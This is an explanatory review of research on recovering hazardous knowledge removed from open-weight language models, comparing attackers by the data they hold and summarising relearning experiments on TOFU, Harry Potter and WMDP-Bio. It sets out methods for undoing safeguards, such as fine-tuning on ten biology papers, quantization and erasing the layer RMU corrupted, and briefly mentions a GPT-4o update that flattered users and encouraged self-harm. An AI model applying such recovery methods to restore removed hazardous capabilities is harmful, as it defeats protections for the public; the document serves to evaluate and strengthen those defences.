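# What data an attacker needs to recover capabilities removed from open-weight AI models

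## Removed capabilities and the data an attacker may hold

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A language model's weights are billions of numbers set by training on a very large body of text, and they store whatever the model knows about virology or Harry Potter. Some of that knowledge could help a person do serious harm, so developers sometimes try to remove it before they publish the model. Anyone who downloads the model can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a chosen and usually small dataset. Fine-tuning sometimes brings the removed knowledge back, which researchers call relearning. Experiments have used fine-tuning data that contained the removed knowledge, data from a neighbouring subject, and data unrelated to it. A removal that withstands one sort of data can fail against another, so the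 attacker's data is a central assumption in any claim that a removal protects the public.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because the copies are on other people's machines. A user who runs the model at home can also leave off the filters, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Nobody monitors how people use the copies, and anyone can fine-tune one.

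Any lasting protection therefore has to be in the weights, which the downloader can change. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. They think developers can aim only for tamper resistance, which means making safeguards withstand enough modification that an attack becomes burdensome.

### Refusal training, unlearning and filtering

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in the model. People routinely remove the refusals by editing the model's weights. The model-hosting site Hugging Face lists over 6,000 models altered this way, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

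Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. Developers hope that an attacker who gets past the model's refusals will still be unable to obtain that knowledge. With pretraining filtering, the developer leaves the chosen text out of the data for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of what it knows, so that the model never learns from it. Filtering is hard to get right because developers may not discover a bad filter until the end of an expensive training run, and a cautious filter also removes harmless documents. But it seems to offer stronger protection. Casper and colleagues report that the best safeguards added after pretraining have withstood several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning in tests by outside teams, while some filtered models have withstood thousands.

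The worry about harmless fine-tuning data began with refusals. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning easily reverses safety training even when the dataset is benign. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) takes this result as a starting point for its work on unlearning. Lost refusals are easy to confuse with failed unlearning. A model that has lost its refusals is answering from knowledge that nobody had tried to remove, so its answers are not evidence of whether removal works. When an unlearned model starts giving correct answers again, either the developer failed to remove the knowledge or the fine-tuning data taught it afresh. The content of the data therefore affects how to interpret the result only when the model had been unlearned.

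### How unlearning methods work

Developers use two sets of text to make a model unlearn something. The forget set contains what the developer wants to remove, and the retain set helps preserve the model's other knowledge. The retain set may cover a subject close to the removed one, such as general biology when the developer is removing knowledge of work on dangerous pathogens. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) write in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the model should ideally behave as if it had been trained from scratch without the forget set. Retraining a large model for each removal costs too much, so practical methods only approximate this result. A common benchmark is TOFU, a set of biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers train a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget some of them.

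Gradient ascent is the simplest method. Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set. Because the loss has no upper limit, each further step can move the weights as far as before, even after the model has stopped producing a passage. The model soon starts producing gibberish, a failure Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. Adding ordinary training on the retain set usually helps.

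Negative preference optimization (NPO) slows the collapse caused by gradient ascent. Let *r* be the probability the current model gives to a forget-set passage divided by the probability the original model gave it. NPO minimises (2/β) log(1 + *r*^β), where β is a positive constant. This in effect multiplies each gradient-ascent step by 2*r*^β/(1 + *r*^β). At the start, *r* and the multiplier are both 1, so the two methods are identical. As the passage becomes improbable, both fall towards zero and the model stops changing. Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that NPO approaches collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

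RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) retrains a few of a model's lower layers to change the signals they pass to later layers. Text on the forget set's subject then produces a fixed vector of noise, while text from the retain set produces nearly the same signals as before. As a result, the model answers questions on the hazardous subject with nonsense. Since RMU does not alter the later layers, facts stored there could well survive.

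*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, classifies gradient ascent and NPO as attempts to remove knowledge and RMU as an attempt to suppress it. It adds that methods meant to remove knowledge may in practice only suppress it. A method's design therefore does not show whether it removed knowledge from a given model or only suppressed it, and relearning experiments are one way to find out.

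### WMDP-Bio as a stand-in

Researchers who want to measure hazardous knowledge without spreading it mostly use WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a test that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The version in common use has 1,273 questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. Academics and consultants wrote questions about knowledge that precedes, borders on or is a component of the dangerous material, and removed those that experts flagged as sensitive. They then used 122 of the removed biology questions as a private check. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for the hazardous knowledge.

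The test measures knowledge, but building a weapon takes more than knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a high score may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. Testers also usually take whichever of the four letters the model rates most probable as its answer, so a model can score well without being able to explain anything. Łucki and colleagues found prompts that restored much of an unlearned model's score without necessarily restoring its ability to hold a conversation. A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, although Li and colleagues take it as a sign that the knowledge is probably missing. An unlearned model can score near 25%, the rate expected from guessing, and still have the facts in its weights.

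### Five levels of attacker data

An attacker may hold anything from the complete forget set to no training text at all. The table shows these levels for a harmless example, a model made to forget the Harry Potter novels.

| Attacker's data | Example |
|---|---|
| Full forget set | The complete text of the novels |
| Part of the forget set | Passages that never name Hermione Granger, where the test is whether the model can name her |
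| Adjacent text | General descriptions of the main characters, where the test is whether the model can recite the novels |
| Unrelated benign data | Encyclopedia articles on other subjects |
| None | No text: the attacker alters the weights directly |

The developer holds the full forget set and has good reason to keep it private. *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves attackers who hold the full set out of its analysis. But an attacker might know much of the content without having the file. Li and colleagues built their biology forget set from published research papers, and a trained specialist might know much of what such papers contain. Recovery with the full forget set proves little on its own, since a model that had never known the subject would also learn from the text. Only unusually fast recovery would suggest that some of the removed knowledge had survived.

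An attacker may hold part of the forget set because it leaked or because they already owned some of the documents. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a paper on methods related to RMU, assumes this sort of exposure. Recovery is best tested on the rest of the forget set, because if the model regains facts that the attacker's portion neither states nor implies, those facts were still in the weights. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier experiment that did not meet this condition. A model was fine-tuned on the first three Harry Potter books, and the test included questions that those books answer directly, such as who Harry's friends are.

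Adjacent text is public text on a nearby subject that does not contain the removed answers. Anyone can get it, but an attacker has to know roughly what the developer removed to choose the right text. A retain set can also count as adjacent text if the developer drew it from a neighbouring field. Benign relearning is the return of removed knowledge after fine-tuning on data that lack it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines the term by requiring that the fine-tuning data and the target data share no items, but two different documents can state the same fact. Recovery from adjacent text is therefore good evidence that knowledge survived only if someone has checked the text for the answers, or has fine-tuned a reference model, which never learned the target knowledge, on the same text to see how much it learns.

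Everyone has access to unrelated benign data, such as WikiText, the collection of Wikipedia articles that Łucki and colleagues used. A business that fine-tunes a model to answer customers' letters also uses such data, and could restore the removed knowledge without intending to or noticing. Such data teach the model almost nothing about the removed subject, so if fine-tuning on them recovers the knowledge, it was still in the model and the fine-tuning disrupted whatever was hiding it.

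An attacker with no data can still change the model's weights. Xu and colleagues describe one way to do this, quantization, which stores each weight at lower precision to save memory. Unlearning often moves a weight only slightly, so rounding can turn the old and new values into the same number, which cancels the change. Quantization can't add knowledge to the model, so a recovery is direct proof that the knowledge had stayed there. This attacker needs the weights and some technical ability.

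### Why the order matters

Every attacker who can fine-tune a model has access to unrelated text such as Wikipedia, whether or not they also have the forget set. A safeguard that fails after fine-tuning on unrelated text therefore fails against all of them, including those who have no expertise in the subject and don't know where to find the hazardous text. But a safeguard that withstands fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles may still fail against someone with a well-chosen textbook.

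Łucki and colleagues use this reasoning to define success. They consider unlearning to have failed if an attacker can regain significant accuracy without changing the weights, or by fine-tuning on data that contain little or no information about the target. By that standard, their finding that ten examples from outside the forget set can undo unlearning is strong evidence of failure, whereas relearning from the whole forget set is to be expected.

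The public is no safer when an attacker teaches a model the removed material afresh than when the attacker recovers it, but the first attacker must already have found the dangerous text and recognized what it was. That attacker may not even need fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues cite a model trained without biothreat material that still answered questions on the subject when given a relevant document. Releasing the weights adds the most harm when the attacker contributes the least, so recovery from unrelated data deserves the most concern.

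### Compute, skill and the original model

Besides data, an attacker needs computing power and skill, and experiments that assume the same data can differ in both. Computing power is seldom a serious obstacle. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they consider it unclear how much the need to obtain training data would hinder an attacker. The skill required is also falling. An expert told Michigan Public that removing refusals used to take a senior data scientist and now takes a laptop costing about $400, though removing refusals is easier than recovering knowledge.

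Access to the model from before unlearning is a larger assumption. Some attacks compare the model's internal signals before and after unlearning to find what changed. Łucki and colleagues and *Beyond Forgetting* both allow their attacker to make this comparison, which fine-tuning does not require.

An attacker who has the original weights has no reason to recover anything. Zephyr-7B, the model used in many of these experiments, is freely available in its unmodified form, and a person who wanted its knowledge of biology would download that version. Researchers use it as a stand-in for a model that is released to the public only after the removal. If the developer has already published an unmodified version, or if one leaks, the removal does nothing against anyone who kept a copy. Hu and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who can fine-tune the unlearned model and has some text to train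 it on, but has neither the original model nor the complete forget set.

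## Recovery from part of the forget set and from public articles

Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of data that an attacker might have: part of the forget set, and text written from public articles on related subjects. In both cases, the fine-tuning text must not directly answer any test question. It can mention the same people or viruses, but a reader with only this text should be unable to answer the questions.

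The same attack could also work without access to the weights, because some companies fine-tune a model on a customer's data and let the customer query the result. Hu and colleagues suggest prompt filters as a simple defence, but these only help when a company runs the model.

### Books by fictitious authors

Hu and colleagues divided the forget set in two to imitate a partial leak. The attacker trains the model on one part, and the test questions cover facts that appear only in the other. TOFU's fictitious authors suit this design because a model can't have read about them elsewhere. Hu's team fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model from Microsoft, on the full set of biographies and then used gradient ascent to make it forget ten of the authors. For each of the ten, the attacker's text named one of the author's books, and the model had to name another.

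One of these authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, wrote *Promise by the Seine*, which appears in the attacker's fine-tuning text, and *Le Petit Sultan*, which does not. When the researchers asked for a second title, the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law", followed by fragments. After 15 steps of fine-tuning (a step is one small update of the weights), it made up a title and then described French cookery. After 30 steps it correctly answered *Le Petit Sultan*. After 48 steps it answered "Promise by the River Algiers", which looks like a variation on the title in the fine-tuning text.

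The unlearned model named a missing book for one of the ten authors after 15 steps, four after 30, three after 48 and two after 60. For comparison, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a reference model, a copy of Phi-1.5 that had never been trained on TOFU, on the attacker's text alone. It named none of the missing books at any stage. The titles must therefore have come from the unlearned model's weights.

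Those figures are for a model that had gone through 30 steps of unlearning. Success rose above 70% when the unlearning was shallower, and recovery became harder when it was deeper. But longer unlearning also damages the model, which was already answering in fragments after 30 steps, and gradient ascent eventually leads to collapse. A later paper, *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025), instead uses sharpness-aware minimization against attackers who hold a few forget-set examples. This training method looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the model's behaviour.

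The attacker also has to stop fine-tuning at the right moment, because success fell after about 40 steps at every depth of unlearning. The researchers could identify that moment because they knew the missing titles. An attacker without them has no direct way to tell that *Le Petit Sultan* is real and "Promise by the River Algiers" is invented, so the peak success rates probably overstate how well the attack would work in practice. However, the scoring was strict about near misses, counting "The Whispering Heart" as a failure when the right title was *The Whisper of Hearts*.

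### Naming Hermione Granger

In a second test of partial exposure, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b on the Harry Potter novels, fan discussions, and questions and answers about the series. They then applied an unlearning method that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had designed for these novels. The method fine-tunes the model on the same text but trains it to predict generic words in place of those specific to Harry Potter. The attacker received one of the novels with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed.

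GPT-4 wrote the ten test questions, all of which have the answer Hermione Granger. One was which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. The unlearned model answered "Emily". After 400 steps of fine-tuning it answered "Hermione Granger", and after 1,600 steps "Dolores Umbridge", another character in the series. The success rate again passed 70% when the unlearning was shallow.

The model must therefore have retained the name after unlearning. But all ten questions have the same answer, so the test measures the recovery of only one name, which the novels repeat constantly. A model that answered "Hermione" every time would have scored 100%. Hu and colleagues also tried a looser version, in which they deleted only the first names "Ron" and "Hermione" and left the surnames. In the example they give, the model matched both first names to the right surnames.

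### Why half of a pair brings back the other half

Hu and colleagues used lists of names to study how fine-tuning on text that omits an unlearned answer can restore that answer. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on lists of common English first names until it could recite them. The forget set contained lists of male names that repeated the pair "Anthony Mark", and they ran unlearning until the model never produced the pair. For the attack, they fine-tuned the model on the same lists, each cut off right after "Anthony" so that the attack data did not contain "Mark". They then gave the model 100 shuffled lists ending in "Anthony" and counted how often it produced the pair.

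| Length of fine-tuning | Pair occurred once in the original training data | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

A language model writes one word at a time. If *x* is the start of a list, the probability that the model continues with the pair is

*p*(Anthony | *x*) × *p*(Mark | *x*, Anthony).

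Methods such as gradient ascent lower the probability of each word given the words before it, so unlearning reduces both factors. The attacker's lists train the model to predict "Anthony" again, which directly raises only the first factor. But when Hu and colleagues measured the prediction loss on both names, the loss on "Mark" fell along with the loss on "Anthony". They conclude that unlearning lowers the probabilities of individual words without removing the association between them. This is probably because the same weights produce both predictions, so reversing the change to one partly reverses the change to the other. Something similar may have happened with Hermione, since the novels repeatedly link her name to Harry's and Ron's.

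Hu and colleagues treat the number of repetitions as a measure of how strongly the two names are linked. But repetition also makes a model memorize the pair more firmly, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. A pair that occurred only once did not come back within 17 steps. If the pattern holds outside lists of names, facts that appeared often in training will be easier to recover than obscure details, and the obscure details may be what an attacker most wants.

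The team then kept the target the same and varied the fine-tuning text.

| Fine-tuning text | Success rate |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English female names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| No fine-tuning | 0% |

Japanese text ending in "Anthony" worked no better than gibberish, so the word alone was not enough. Female names did somewhat better, but the gap between 20% and 9% is only 11 prompts out of 100, for one pair of names in one model. Hu and colleagues take these results as evidence that relearning works better when the text is more closely related to the forget set. The female names are related to the target in subject, but they are also lists of English names, as the forget set is. The result therefore also fits the later argument in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that sentence form matters more than topic. Even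 gibberish raised success above zero, which suggests that disturbing the weights can undo a little of the unlearning whatever the text.

### Reciting a Harry Potter passage

An attacker who has none of the forget set can still find text on the same subject. Hu and colleagues made a chat version of Llama-2-7b memorize an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* and then unlearn it. They used GPT-4 to generate the attacker's text, which gave general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, such as their families, wands and personalities. They made sure this text contained none of the excerpt. They tested the model on 15 chunks of 80 words each, giving it the first half of each chunk to continue.

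The researchers scored the continuations with Rouge-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical text. The model scored 0.84 before unlearning. Five unlearning methods lowered the score to between 0.01 and 0.23, and fine-tuning on the character facts raised it to between 0.44 and 0.78. Recovery was greatest after gradient ascent (0.78) and NPO (0.72). In one case the model completed a sentence about owls and letters word for word. In another it failed to continue the passage but produced phrases from elsewhere in the excerpt.

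*Rethinking Benign Relearning* uses this experiment to introduce the phenomenon, and the comparison with a reference model is convincing. A Llama-2 model that had not memorized the excerpt scored 0.1446 before fine-tuning on the character facts and 0.1407 afterwards, so it learned nothing about the wording of the passage from the facts. Even a model that hasn't memorized a passage produces text that overlaps with it a little, because all English prose shares common words. Three of the five unlearned models scored 0.03 or less, well below that level, so unlearning had made their output far less like the novel than the reference model's.

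The effect also occurs in image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made classifiers forget particular training examples and then fine-tuned them on the retain set, which contained none of those examples. Accuracy on the forgotten examples rose from about 50% to nearly 100%.

### Public articles and the WMDP questions

In all their tests on authors, names and novels, Hu and colleagues removed knowledge that they had just added or reinforced by fine-tuning. Hazardous knowledge usually enters a model during pretraining, from many scattered documents, and may not behave the same way. Their WMDP experiment addresses this case, using the benchmark's biology and cybersecurity questions and two models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8b.

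To build the attacker's text, the researchers picked 15 questions that the unlearned model could no longer answer and found public articles on the subjects those questions mention. They had GPT-4 write general background on those subjects, then had a language model remove any answers it found in the text. The test used 70 questions, 40 on biology and 30 on cybersecurity. The researchers removed the four answer options from each question, so the model had to write its own answer, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10.

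The study compared five unlearning methods: gradient ascent, NPO, gradient difference, KL minimization and SCRUB. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. KL minimization instead penalizes the model when its predictions on the retain set drift from the original model's. SCRUB alternates between pushing predictions on the forget set away from the original model's and restoring performance on the retain set. Before unlearning, Zephyr scored 5.92 and Llama-3 scored 3.69.

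| Method | Zephyr, unlearned | Zephyr, relearned | Llama-3, unlearned | Llama-3, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.27 | 6.2 | 2.41 | 4.0 |
| Gradient difference | 1.29 | 6.13 | 1.0 | 3.03 |
| KL minimization | 2.19 | 6.14 | 2.61 | 3.93 |
| NPO | 1.29 | 4.97 | 1.38 | 3.47 |
| SCRUB | 1.06 | 5.87 | 1.06 | 3.43 |

Every method failed on both models. In half of the ten cases, the relearned model scored higher than the original, which recovery alone can't explain. Either the model learned something new from the background text, or fine-tuning made it write in a way that GPT-4 scores highly.

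These scores may be unreliable for other reasons too. *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned Models Through Targeted Relearning Attacks* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), an early draft of the same paper, reports a score of 5.38 for the unmodified Zephyr, about half a point less than the published version does. Gaps of that size between methods may therefore mean little. GPT-4, which graded the answers, could also score them too generously. Asked about attacking a smart home, one relearned model wrote a general essay on smart homes, including the government's role in keeping them secure. GPT-4 gave it 6, against 7 for the original model's answer. Such an essay may draw more on the background text than on recovered knowledge.

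Multiple-choice scores, which don't depend on a judge, also show recovery. After gradient ascent, accuracy on WMDP questions was 24.67%, about what guessing would give. Fine-tuning on gibberish left it at 25.05%, while fine-tuning on relevant background text in English raised it to 47.79%. Hu and colleagues give 51.77% as the accuracy of the unmodified Zephyr, so the English text seems to have restored most of what the model had lost. Background text in German raised accuracy to 43.76%, even though it shared little of its wording with the English questions.

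### Whether the background text gave the answers away

The 15 source questions and the 70 test questions come from the same pool and overlap. Hu and colleagues describe giving GPT-4 "evaluation questions" when it wrote the background text, and one question about influenza appears both as an example source question and among the 70 test questions. For any question on both lists, the attacker had text written specifically for that question.

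The overlap can't account for the whole result, however. Even if all 15 source questions were among the 70 and the relearned Zephyr scored a perfect 10 on each, it would still have needed an average of about 5.2 on the other 55 to reach its overall average of 6.2. That is far above the 1.27 it averaged after unlearning. But several test questions concern the same few viruses, so background written for one question may have helped with others.

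The researchers relied on a language model to keep answers out of the text, but it can miss answers that the text only implies. They did not run a reference model on the WMDP questions. Zephyr learned biology during pretraining, so there was no copy without that knowledge to compare it with. Later experiments avoid this problem by using facts that can't be inferred from one another. The evidence that the WMDP knowledge survived is therefore strong, but less conclusive than the evidence for the invented book titles or the Harry Potter passage, where a reference model learned nothing useful from the same text.

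The attacker in this experiment also had the WMDP questions to guide the choice of articles. An attacker without the questions might choose worse articles.

### Cheaper unlearning and other models

Developers can save computing power by unlearning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When Hu and colleagues used it on Zephyr, the score fell from 5.92 to 1.67 with gradient ascent, 1.09 with gradient difference and 1 with NPO. Fine-tuning on the background text raised the scores to 5.2, 5.2 and 5.08, which shows that LoRA unlearning is fragile. The researchers conclude that LoRA makes unlearning easier to reverse, but their scores don't clearly support this, since the gradient ascent and gradient difference scores both recovered to more than 6 when unlearning had changed all the weights.

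More unlearning made little difference to the relearned score. In the early draft, Hu and colleagues extended gradient ascent from 47 steps to 60, which lowered the unlearned score from 1.67 to 1.16 and the relearned score from 5.2 to 4.86. On this evidence, more unlearning is a weaker defence for WMDP than it was for the fictitious authors.

All the models are old and small. Zephyr and the two Llama models date from 2023 and 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters, while gpt-oss-120b has more than ten times as many. A larger model may store a fact in more places, which would make it harder to remove, but these experiments can't show whether that happens. Hu and colleagues also left out Llama-3-8b-Instruct, a stronger version of one of their models, because common unlearning methods failed to remove its WMDP knowledge. They suspect that unlearning from academic articles doesn't carry over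 well to a model trained to answer questions.

### RMU and written answers

The results for RMU were different. The unmodified Zephyr model answered 51.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and scored 5.92 on written answers. RMU reduced these figures to 30.9% and 1.89. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU model on the background text, its multiple-choice accuracy rose to 48.1%, recovering more than four fifths of the loss. But its written score rose only to 2.24, and most of its written answers repeated a single word or fragment.

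An undated forum post, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, describes a similar gap in two RMU-type models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. An edit to the models' internal signals raised their WMDP-Bio scores, but in a small sample of the answers that changed, the written reasoning supported the correct option in only 40% of cases for one model and 47% for the other. Among answers that had been correct all along, the figures were 63% and 60%, so some of the incoherence existed before the edit. The multiple-choice score therefore overstates the recovery for an attacker who wants an explanation or a plan.

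When Hu and colleagues erased the layer that RMU had corrupted and then fine-tuned the model on the same background text, the written score rose to 4.84, although multiple-choice accuracy reached only 40.3%. This suggests that much of the knowledge was still in parts of the model that RMU had left unchanged, and that the earlier written answers were poor because the corrupted layer kept that knowledge out of the model's output. The attack requires knowing which layer the developer altered.

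## Recovery from a handful of unrelated examples

The attacker in Hu and colleagues' WMDP experiment had background text on the subjects of the test questions. Łucki and colleagues tested attackers who had less data, between 5 and 1,000 examples, which in some runs came from outside the forget set. Their best-known result is that ten "unrelated" examples, taken from biology papers, restored most of a model's lost accuracy on WMDP-Bio. Later tests with text on other subjects have given mixed results.

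### Three protected versions of one model

Łucki and colleagues compared three protected versions of Zephyr-7B. They used an existing public model for RMU and made the other two themselves, one with NPO and one with direct preference optimization (DPO). Developers often use DPO to train models to refuse. It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one.

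To build the pairs, the researchers had a small OpenAI model write multiple-choice questions from the WMDP papers. For questions on hazardous subjects, the preferred response was one of 80 stock refusals and the rejected response was the correct answer. For questions on general biology, they swapped the two so that the model would keep answering them. The NPO version treated the hazardous answers as text to forget and added ordinary training on harmless material, because NPO alone quickly wrecked the model.

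Refusal training with DPO was the baseline, because an unlearning method that is just as easy to reverse offers little extra protection against someone who has the weights.

The team fine-tuned each version on examples from the forget set, the retain set or WikiText, then measured its accuracy on WMDP-Bio and MMLU. They used MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, to check whether the model still worked.

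### Ten examples from the retain set

The unprotected model answered 64.4% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. The table gives the accuracy of each protected version before and after fine-tuning.

| Safeguard | Before fine-tuning | After ten retain-set examples | Share of lost accuracy regained | After five forget-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% | 62.4% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% | 47.4% |
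| DPO | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% | 57.3% |

The share regained is the rise in accuracy divided by the accuracy lost to the safeguard. For RMU this is (61.6 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9), or 31.7 points out of 34.5. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three versions recovered completely. With ten examples, each model lost less than two points on MMLU, so it remained about as useful to the attacker as before.

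RMU did worse than refusal training in this test. NPO resisted recovery best, and Łucki and colleagues see signs that it removes knowledge more deeply. It also reduced general performance more, scoring 52.1% on MMLU against 57.1% for RMU and 58.1% for the original model.

The size of the RMU recovery is hard to explain as new learning. The model went from about 380 correct answers out of 1,273 to about 780, compared with about 820 for the original model. It couldn't have learned the answers to about 400 more questions from ten excerpts of general biology papers, which were on other topics and at most a couple of pages each.

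That argument is weaker for the complete recovery with 1,000 examples, because those examples contain a good deal of biology. Fine-tuning the unprotected Zephyr on them would have shown how much biology a model learns from them, but Łucki and colleagues report no such run. The recovery with ten examples, though smaller, is therefore better evidence that the knowledge had survived.

A leak of the forget set would have given an attacker surprisingly little advantage over using a few ordinary biology papers from the retain set. Five forget-set examples did about as well as ten retain-set examples against RMU and DPO, and worse against NPO. The comparison isn't exact, because the numbers of examples differ and the forget-set figures are the best results the team obtained.

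Some of the NPO and DPO models' recovery may come from practising the test format. The researchers rewrote all the fine-tuning data for these two models, including the WikiText articles, as multiple-choice questions like those in the test. The DPO model had learned to refuse such questions, and the fine-tuning trained it to answer them. The RMU model was fine-tuned on plain text, so practice with the format can't explain its recovery.

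### What "unrelated" meant

Łucki and colleagues call the retain-set examples "unrelated information". The WMDP team drew that set from general biology papers, left out every paper in the forget set, and used keywords to exclude topics that the test covers. One of the papers is about drug treatment for hairy cell leukaemia, a rare blood cancer, and would not help someone trying to build a weapon. "Unrelated" is fair in that sense, but the forget set also consists of biology papers, so the two sets share a broad subject and a style of writing.

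The researchers describe the retain set as having very low mutual information with the removed knowledge, meaning that one reveals almost nothing about the other. They infer this from how the set was built and do not measure it. Unlearning does not separate the two precisely. Li and colleagues, who created WMDP, found that their method also lowered accuracy in neighbouring fields such as introductory virology.

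WikiText is much closer to what most readers would call unrelated data. Łucki and colleagues plot how accuracy changed as they fine-tuned on more of it, but they don't give the accuracies as numbers. The figures of 61.6%, 52.7% and 57.0% all come from fine-tuning on the retain set, so they don't show that ten Wikipedia articles can undo unlearning.

Later experiments suggest that Wikipedia text is much less effective at restoring removed knowledge. *Beyond Forgetting* repeated the fine-tuning test on two variants of RMU. One variant adds a chosen vector to the model's internal signals on hazardous text, and the other removes the part of the signals that lies along such a vector. The attacker's data came from the forget set, the WMDP retain set or WikiText, again in amounts from 5 to 1,000 examples. Small numbers of examples from the forget or retain set fully restored the knowledge, but WikiText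 did not restore it.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports a similar result. After fine-tuning on WikiText, unlearned models recovered some accuracy but stayed well below the original model on both the biology and the cybersecurity questions. They recovered more when the researchers had added random noise during unlearning, a technique meant to make unlearned models more robust in other ways. The two papers share a lead author and use similar methods, so they are weaker evidence than two independent replications would be.

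The word "unrelated" is nevertheless still used, even in *Beyond Forgetting*, which cites Łucki and colleagues for recovery through fine-tuning on "forget-unrelated tasks". The WikiText results don't support the idea that any customer who fine-tunes the model on ordinary text will restore the knowledge, though a developer who reads only the headline could conclude this.

### A block over intact knowledge

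Ten examples could be enough if unlearning leaves the knowledge in place and adds something that stops the model from using it. RMU, with its fixed vector of noise, fits this description well. Łucki and colleagues found that certain keywords trigger the noise, which then persists for the rest of the prompt. The same noise may block hundreds of facts, so an attacker who stops it would recover them all at once without needing to know any of them.

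Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, derive a condition under which training on one set of examples improves a model's predictions on another. Let *L* be the model's average prediction loss on the facts the attacker wants. Let *g*ₜ be the gradient of that loss, which is the direction in which changing the weights raises it fastest, and let *g*ₛ be the gradient of the loss on the attacker's fine-tuning examples. A training step of size η moves the weights by −η*g*ₛ, and the loss afterwards satisfies

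*L*(after) ≤ *L*(before) − η(*g*ₜ · *g*ₛ) + ½βη²‖*g*ₛ‖²,

where β limits how sharply the gradient can change along the way. The last term contains η², so it becomes negligible when the step is small. The loss on the wanted facts then falls as long as *g*ₜ · *g*ₛ is positive, which means that the two gradients point in broadly the same direction.

Fine-tuning examples can meet this condition without containing the wanted answers. If the same block raises the loss on both sets of text, weakening it lowers both losses, and the two gradients will tend to agree. A general biology paper probably triggers some of RMU's noise, because it shares vocabulary with the hazardous papers. An article about a football club probably doesn't, so changing the layers that produce the noise would do little to lower the loss on it. However, a lower loss doesn't guarantee correct answers, and the formula describes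 a single small step, whereas fine-tuning takes many.

A result in *Beyond Forgetting* supports this explanation. The paper unlearned biology and cybersecurity together, using the same vector for both. In the version closest to RMU, which adds a random vector, unlearning cut WMDP-Bio accuracy from 63.9% to 26.8%. Five biology texts from the forget set raised it to 59.0%, while five cybersecurity texts, which presumably contained no biology, raised it to 58.1%. The two sets of text were alike in that unlearning had taught the model to respond to both with the same disturbance.

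Five examples were not always enough. When the researchers replaced the random vector with one associated with positive sentiment, fine-tuning on five biology texts raised accuracy only from 26.5% to 29.1%. With a vector associated with truthfulness, accuracy fell from 29.7% to 25.3% and the MMLU score dropped by more than seven points, so the fine-tuning seems to have damaged the model. Larger samples restored the knowledge. The number of examples an attacker needs can therefore depend on details of the unlearning method unrelated to how much knowledge is left.

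Refusal training can also be shallow in that its effect depends on the prompt's format. Łucki and colleagues trained one DPO model only on prompts in the format that chat programs use. It scored 28.7% on WMDP-Bio questions in that format and 46.8% on the same questions without it, so changing the surrounding punctuation and labels restored much of what the model appeared to have lost. They then applied the chat format to only half of the training examples, which produced the 27.9% model in the table.

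They also recovered much of the knowledge without any fine-tuning, by changing prompts, editing internal signals or deleting small groups of weights. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, suggests that fine-tuning works because it should make the model "try" to answer, which helps only if the information is still in the weights.

### Why Wikipedia may be a weak test

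The failure of WikiText may not generalize to other unrelated data. The published RMU model used WikiText as its retain set, and so did the experiments in *Beyond Forgetting*. Unlearning had therefore trained these models to keep their internal signals on Wikipedia text close to the originals. If that training worked, fine-tuning on more Wikipedia text has little to correct.

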